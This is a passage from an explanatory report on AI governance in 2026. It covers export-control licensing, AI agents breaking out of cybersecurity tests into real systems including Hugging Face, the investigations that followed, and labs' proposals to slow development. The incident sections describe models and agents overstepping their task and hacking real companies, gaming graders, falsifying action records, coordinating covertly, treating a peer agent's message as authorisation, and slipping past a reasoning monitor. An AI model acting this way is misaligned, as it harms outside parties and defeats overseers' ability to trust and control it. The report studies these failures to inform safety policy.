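Anthropic was already fighting the administration over military uses of Claude, so people had wondered whether the June letter was a punishment. The restriction on GPT-5.6 made that seem less likely. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the restriction as a sign that the policy applied to the whole industry.

Groups that often disagree about regulation concluded that the supposedly voluntary order was compulsory in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, says its author had expected the order to become a system of compulsory preapproval and saw the events of June as proof that it had. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the framework voluntary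 "in name only".

Their argument depends on what other companies learned from the June letter. The Commerce Department can cut off a developer's foreign customers overnight, and a company that sells a model over the internet can hardly do without those customers. A developer that has watched this happen to a rival will probably treat a request to hold back a release as mandatory. Officials then have a veto over releases, though Congress never voted to give them one. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have used the order itself to create compulsory licensing, because it cited no statute that would allow this.

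The administration's formal position is that no licensing system exists. Trump had disclaimed one, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and that no such review was required (S&P Global (2026)). There is also a reasonable case for speed and some secrecy, because officials can't wait for a new law if a model helps attackers, and publishing a classified benchmark might show hostile states what to look for.

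But the government could keep a benchmark secret and still publish its procedure. A licensing agency would normally publish who must apply, how long a decision takes and how to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", while agreeing with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. RANE instead objected that limits on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors sell theirs. The June restrictions lasted only weeks, so they are weak evidence for such a large effect.

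### Break-ins during tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported three break-ins. Anthropic found a fourth in August.

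All four happened in exercises called capture the flag, in which a model must get into a target computer and retrieve a piece of secret information. The companies run such tests with some safeguards switched off to learn what a model could do for an attacker. One outside partner had built all of Anthropic's exercises. Each prompt described a fictional scenario with no internet access, but the partner's test environment was connected to the real internet by mistake.

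| Model | What it did | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put a malicious package in a public store of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database | The most worrying case. The model disregarded strong evidence that it was on the real internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | The model recognised that the company was real but almost never questioned whether it had permission |
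| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real | Stopping may have been luck, since the model usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the test |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

In July Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, after rerunning the Mythos 5 test from various points and changing the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

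Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no attempt to conceal their actions during the incidents, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. But when Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, the model admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see the answer.

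In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still did so about 30 percent of the time. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would also have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as unreal. A separate system that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

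Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). In a test it started on July 25, the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond their instructions. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another laboratory's models, according to OpenAI.

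Meta and Google also confirmed cases. CNN reported Meta's in August, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express reported Google's first known case in September, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. So the problem was not confined to one company's training methods or one contractor's mistake.

### The attack on Hugging Face

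The OpenAI incident was much larger. The company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task an agent, a copy of a model working by itself, has to use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw did not allow an attack. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents that could not succeed honestly usually looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up.

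On July 8 they found a way to leave messages for each other in a software service they shared. They also reached the internet, broke into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used it as a base. On July 10 they turned to Hugging Face, whose staff cut them off on July 13. Agents then moved further into OpenAI's own network, where they gained full control of a research cluster on July 19.

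OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. Agents in training had been leaving each other messages since May 12, and later that month an internal team saw both the messages and forbidden internet access. On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the service, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7. The leaders who handled the outage did not know how much the agents had been cooperating. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until July 20.

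### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 percent of those involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use.

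Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated grader would check how they had obtained each flag. Most of what they did next, including the attack, was an attempt to learn how that grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first evening and received full marks.

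The agents organised themselves surprisingly well. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents with little working time left to run experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own results. Some developed ways to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7 percent of the records contained small, obvious tests of this. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were trying to deceive the grader and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. This is only partly reassuring, because a falsified record misleads anyone who later relies on it.

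Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. In one exchange OpenAI describes, an agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part. Of the agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack, over 90 percent joined.

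OpenAI and the investigators differ slightly on the agents' motive. OpenAI says a primary motive was to look up solutions online, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted information about the grader. If agents wanted answers, hiding the answers might help prevent attacks, but agents that want to manipulate their own assessment have a reason to attack whatever they think assesses them.

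OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, which excluded the early messages in May and most of the later break-in to its own network. The investigators had six days on the premises and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they stated that they had noted every removal important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

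The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it. They could not rule out that it had misled them. The basic counts are probably sound, because the investigators could trace messages back to the agents that sent them, but their account of what the agents were thinking is less certain.

### The harm and OpenAI's response

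The agents ran their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data, including several database records and private code repositories. Some copies of GPT-5.6 Sol put private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised how OpenAI worked with his company (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

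The cyberattack did modest damage, but it alarmed people because nobody had ordered it. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, thought it might be the last one. Dario Amodei later used it to argue for slowing AI development.

OpenAI accepted much of the blame. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents had increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and the training had rewarded this. The company had also left off protections that it used elsewhere. It monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. It estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the instructions and controls around ChatGPT cut the models' tendency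 to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

OpenAI shut down the research model and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. The company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools during training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also began to train models to stop and report when a task is impossible. By the end of September it had announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Chinese news report *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (凤凰网, 2026).

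### The warnings inside OpenAI

On September 29, The New York Times reported that two employees had warned OpenAI's executives months before the attack. The article, republished by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), drew on emails in which the employees worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

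A Chinese summary, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), includes OpenAI's reply. Spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report and concern seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and acts promptly on flaws that outside researchers report. He added that OpenAI had slowed some AI development and knew it had to improve its safety work faster.

The Times saw the emails, so the warning is hard to dispute. Only the two employees have said that nothing changed afterwards, but OpenAI's August report makes their claim plausible, since the monitoring that might have caught the agents was not running. If the employees meant this kind of monitoring, acting on their warning could well have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

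Other staff had complained about security since before ChatGPT, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with the matter said employees had taken their concerns to top executives and the board. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. The complaints were mostly about spies and thieves, not models escaping from tests. OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted systems. One person familiar with the matter said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

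### Which promises applied

The break-ins happened during tests that the companies had promised to run. At the White House in 2023, they had agreed to test major new models for dangerous abilities, including hacking, but none of the eight commitments required them to contain a model during the test. Most of the safeguards in their later frameworks were meant to stop outsiders from misusing a released model or stealing its weights, and neither had happened in these cases.

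OpenAI's legally binding Frontier Governance Framework was not much help either. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework mostly covers models deployed outside the company, and a model meant purely for internal research carried out most of the attack. California's attorney general has instead sued over OpenAI's public assurances about its testing.

The promises to stop had mixed results. OpenAI paused important training at real cost, which is more than sceptics of voluntary commitments might have expected. But it paused after a break-in at another company, not because a test had shown that a model had reached a capability threshold. Anthropic's checks before release similarly gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

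Better containment would help, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its four cases. But containment may not be enough for stronger models. OpenAI had tested its isolation before the agents got through it, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that laboratories could no longer guarantee they could contain such agents.

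Disclosure worked better, but it depended on the companies' goodwill. OpenAI and Anthropic both published unflattering findings, and Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR at least eight weeks and access to records from outside the incident dates. Anthropic had found its fourth case only while collecting material for METR. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that voluntary reports had not been enough and called for mandatory incident reporting, with the power to investigate serious cases. An investigator with that power would not have needed OpenAI to agree on which dates and questions to examine.

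## AI companies call for slower development, July to December 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, arguing that a company that slowed down alone would let its least careful rivals set the pace. In July, employees of the leading laboratories asked for a way to slow down together. By the end of November, the laboratories' chief executives had joined the call, and Anthropic had delayed a large training run without waiting for the others.

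### The employees' letter

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies that build frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by August 2. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who now works at Safe Superintelligence, all signed.

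The signatories wanted the means to slow development if it ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They asked for less than the campaigners who had demanded a six-month pause in 2023. But unlike most of the 2023 signatories, who were asking other people to stop, they were asking for limits on their own employers.

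OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI said it believed that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to US government-led work on the tools for doing so. It did not say how fast would be too fast. Anthropic had taken a similar position on June 4, when it became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Claude was then already writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code.

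### A resignation and an essay

In early September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and posted a statement that industry leaders were "gambling with our lives" (Murphy 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Jan Leike had also resigned publicly over safety when he left OpenAI in 2024, but Coxon's accusation covered the whole industry.

Days later, on September 12, Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. He gave reasons other than the earlier event, and his position had been shifting for most of the year, but people have connected the essay to that event because of the timing.

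In January, Amodei set out in *The Adolescence of Technology* to map the risks of powerful AI and begin a "battle plan" against them. He called the coming period a "rite of passage" that would test humanity. Axios quoted this description in *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

By June, Amodei wanted binding law. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures, because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find security flaws had ended that uncertainty. He wanted the government to regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft. Outside testers would examine every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government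 could then block or reverse a release. He thought tougher measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon" if the strongest systems came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, but he did not want to "get ahead of ourselves".

Three months later, Amodei had decided that testing models before release was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He added that this did not mean halting training. Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

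Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of this, and could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for automated research, which is consistent with his account, though the company based the declaration partly on models it expected to build.

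The second was the attack on Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei thought that more capable agents with the same disregard for limits could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The July attack can't confirm this guess about how quickly abilities will grow. But it did show that hundreds of agents would join an intrusion that many of them recognised as outside their task, so agents like these would only have to become more capable, not more hostile, to do the damage he feared.

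Amodei still thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because companies would not have known what to do with the time. He wrote that trying to align such weak models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He has a point about the research, but the organisers of the 2023 letter had also wanted time to set up regulators, auditors and shared safety rules, which did not require stronger models. Much of that work was still undone when Amodei wrote his essay.

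### Three steps, one of them a promise

The September plan has three steps, and Anthropic promised only the first.

1. Each frontier company gives a team of embedded evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that outsiders can check whether it follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever its competitors did.
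2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". This needs the whole industry and, for some kinds of agreement, help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Amodei put evaluators first because nobody can trust a promise to slow down without a way to check it. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's system cards and Risk Reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but he conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) highlights this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

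Amodei described several levels of ambition for the third step, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports. The most feasible was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models for such dangers before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest. Amodei argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast, and he compared such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent.

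Anthropic soon acted on its own promise, announcing on September 18 that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models and test their safeguards. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic pays Accenture itself, though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

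On October 15 Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. METR is a nonprofit that had already reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also named SecureBio as an evaluator and said it was in early talks with Hugging Face. It wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's money, but it earns part of its revenue by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has more to lose from an alarming finding than METR does.

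Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Some findings would help a thief or an attacker, but a company that decides what counts as sensitive keeps some control over what the public learns. In its earlier review of the August Risk Report, METR was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything, which is a sensible safeguard against abuse of that power.

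The other two steps depended on governments and had only begun by the end of November. Companies had signed an accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with outside evaluators, and the United States and China had agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

### What the rivals agreed to

Amodei's competitors responded the day he published the essay. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed slower development, even if it meant less growth (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

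Sam Altman came closest to a concrete promise. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, which it did in November. ABC News reported that he also welcomed a "federal framework" of safety standards and said OpenAI did not need to wait for it before acting. Elon Musk, whose AI company now operates as SpaceXAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call for a slowdown. Supporting a slower industry commits a company to much less than accepting a limit on its own next model, and the companies agreed on no common limit that weekend.

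The endorsements still mattered because none of these laboratories had paused when outsiders asked them to in 2023, and people debating Anthropic's policy had treated the others' refusal to slow down as fixed. If all four would rather go slower, the main obstacle is that none of them trusts the rest to do the same. Outside checks and a common rule could at least reduce that distrust.

### The antitrust problem

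Amodei had warned that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging". Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back products, because customers then get less choice and pay more. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to delay their next models, they could appear to be doing this, whatever their motive.

Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let the companies discuss safety. Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption. This is correct for anything a company does by itself, such as admitting evaluators or postponing a release, but it does not help with a joint limit on training, the part of the plan that would address the collective action problem.

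On September 18, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The claim looks hard to prove if it rests only on public statements, since American courts generally require evidence of an actual agreement, not just similar statements by rivals. But even a weak lawsuit can make companies' lawyers nervous about the private talks needed to develop any common standard.

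Companies could use a formal antitrust exemption to protect their market shares under the cover of safety. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss. A law that set the pace of development for every company would avoid much of the difficulty, because the companies would not need an agreement with each other.

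### Five principles for a law

On November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed the outline of such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which names five principles. Lifland (2026) quotes most of them at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

| Principle | What a company or the government would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A company assesses alignment, monitoring and security each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents |
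| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test frontier models, whether or not the company agrees |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company admits outsiders who can judge its safety practices and check that they work as described |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | A company waits, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it uses a significantly stronger model to improve the abilities of later ones |
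| Pacing the frontier | The government slows development, preferably by blocking models that reach certain abilities without matching safeguards |

The government would be able to block the training and internal use of a model as well as its release, whereas in June Amodei had proposed that power only for releases. The extension reflects the July attack on Hugging Face, which was carried out mostly by a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell. Amodei also wanted a well-defined procedure to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had reason to care about this, because an unpublished government letter had forced it to withdraw two models in June.

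The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement. AI companies have long used models for small jobs such as cleaning data, and Amodei did not want to stop that. But he thought it could soon become possible for a model to build its successor without human intervention or understanding, and for that successor to build the next. He thought no company should do this. The wait would give a company time to study each new model before it could influence later ones. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially.

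A company that improved its models in many small steps might argue that no single step brought "significantly greater capabilities", and so avoid the wait. To prevent this, the agency would have to measure progress over several models, which is hard when the tests keep going out of date.

Amodei considered two methods for the fifth principle. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or stop them from training or deploying models that reached set levels of ability before their safeguards caught up. He was open to both but more "enthusiastic" about the second, because it rewards companies for making their technology safer (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

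The second method is close to what Anthropic promised in 2023 and abandoned in February 2026, except that the law would apply it to every company. That answers the objection that a company would put itself at a disadvantage by stopping alone, but not Anthropic's other objection, that tests had failed to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold. Regulators would face the same ambiguous results, and companies' lawyers would dispute each one. Lifland prefers limits on computing power for this stage, though he also supports letting the government block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

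Amodei wanted federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. He also said that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed on both points but was not persuaded by the "race to the top", Amodei's name for the strategy of leading the field and drawing rivals towards better practices. Amodei admits that a company in the lead also speeds everyone up. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's practices are still too far from adequate to justify that acceleration.

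### What Anthropic held back

On November 30 Amodei also described four restraints that Anthropic had placed on itself. News reports sometimes confused them with one another. Johnson, for example, describes a six-week delay of a release, but the six-week restraint applied to training.

The first restraint was a delay in pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic moved this stage for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later than planned. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress was too slow. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely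 more than a few months apart.

The second was an experimental wait. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic would hold off for 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei proposed for the law.

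Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, because it had found them "not yet at the standard" that stronger models needed. It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. These decisions are the closest to what the old Responsible Scaling Policy required, which was to hold back a model if its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic made them after it had stopped promising to, which is some evidence for those who thought the company would act without a binding rule, although it can reverse the decisions at any time.

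Anthropic reassigned staff as well as delaying its next model. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Reversing a transfer of that size is harder than restarting a training run.

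Outsiders can't yet tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying training. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that faking such a public claim would be risky because an employee could expose it. The evaluators inside the company could determine whether the delay changed its plans if they see the original training schedule. Investors were not alarmed, and the shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened.

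Amodei rejected a general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he added that if Anthropic stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop" (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This promise is even looser than the clause in OpenAI's Charter about helping a rival, because Anthropic has not named the evidence that would change its mind or anyone outside the company who could judge it.

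### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate the effect of these measures by simulating the period in which AI takes over more and more of the work of improving AI. Its researchers add a policy, such as a wait between models, and measure how much later the simulation reaches certain milestones. The results vary widely, so Lifland reports the median.

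| Measure | Median delay in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, for the same two milestones |

The first result is surprisingly small. Six weeks are 42 days, so the delay passes on only

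$$\frac{2}{42} \approx 5\% \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{3}{42} \approx 7\%$$

of its length. The main reason is probably that Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can keep finding better methods while the big run waits, and then start it with those methods in hand. Lifland thinks that the simulation somewhat underestimates the delay.

A wait between models has a larger effect because it applies again with every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's simulation themselves and looked at the arrival of superintelligence. A 60-day wait postponed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Each day of waiting therefore bought

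$$\frac{126}{60} = 2.1 \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{37}{14} \approx 2.6$$

days overall. It did not buy more because researchers could go on working with the previous model, which was only slightly worse.

In September Amodei had hoped that pacing would give safety research "an extra year or two". If each day of waiting gained 2.1 days, a company would have to wait about 174 days after every model to gain one year. Each day gained less under the longer wait, so the real figure could be higher. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals in their current form would not provide the extra time he wanted.

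All these numbers come from one simulation and depend on its assumption that AI will soon greatly speed up its own development. Lifland's figures for the longer wait are also generous, because he assumed it started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. But the simulation measures only when dangerous abilities arrive. Anthropic delayed training mainly to protect the weights and improve alignment, and six weeks of good security work could be worth far more than three days if it stops a theft.

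### OpenAI's steps and the fears of its staff

OpenAI endorsed Amodei's essay and also took steps of its own, though much of this followed from its own accident. It had already paused important training after the July attack, and it later decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In September it said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work, ABC News reported. Anthropic, which had also been preparing a share offering, held its own in November and raised $81 billion.

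Postponing a share offering can relieve some of the pressure to release a new model, because a company about to sell shares wants impressive products and no delays, but it does not make the model safer. OpenAI also gave up, at least for a while, a large source of money in a business that needs enormous amounts of it. Outsiders can't tell how much safety concerns influenced the decision, because a company under investigation for a serious break-in might have struggled to get a good price for its shares anyway.

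From September to November 30, Altman held fairly consistently that OpenAI would take some measures alone but would accept a real limit on its progress only if its rivals did too. On November 30, the same day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed joint limits.

Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found the internal models hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

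Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from criminal misuse, but a company could still use such a model to build the next one, and the July attack had begun inside a laboratory. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

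## How governments answered, September to December 2026

By mid-September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies had said they would accept slower development. Dario Amodei wanted the government to help arrange it, but President Trump did not. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on September 29 he promised not to "stifle" a technology he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution. The same day he told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

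Trump had made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy in January 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a slowdown. If AI brings wealth and military strength, any delay would postpone those gains, and Chinese companies could use the time to catch up. Axios reported a different objection from Trump's adviser David Sacks, who called Amodei's November outline for a law "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to suit themselves.

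Trump and Amodei are closer on China than their public quarrel suggests, since Amodei also rejects a general halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree about how much of its lead the United States can give up for safety. Sacks's complaint has some force against costly requirements that a company worth over a trillion dollars can easily meet, but less against a waiting period between models, which would hold back the leading companies most.

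### The White House Accord

Trump's alternative was a voluntary agreement. On September 29 he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term he wants federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The company signatories were Anthropic's Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The text fits on one page, and Trump called it "morally binding".

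webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording. Each company promises four "layers" of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors the abilities and alignment of its models during training and after release, with attention to cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. It also makes sure that its models do not break into computer systems.
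2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from everyone involved.

The Accord addresses a gap, since most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 did not mention internal audit. The first layer also responds to the summer's break-ins, which the 2023 White House commitments had not covered.

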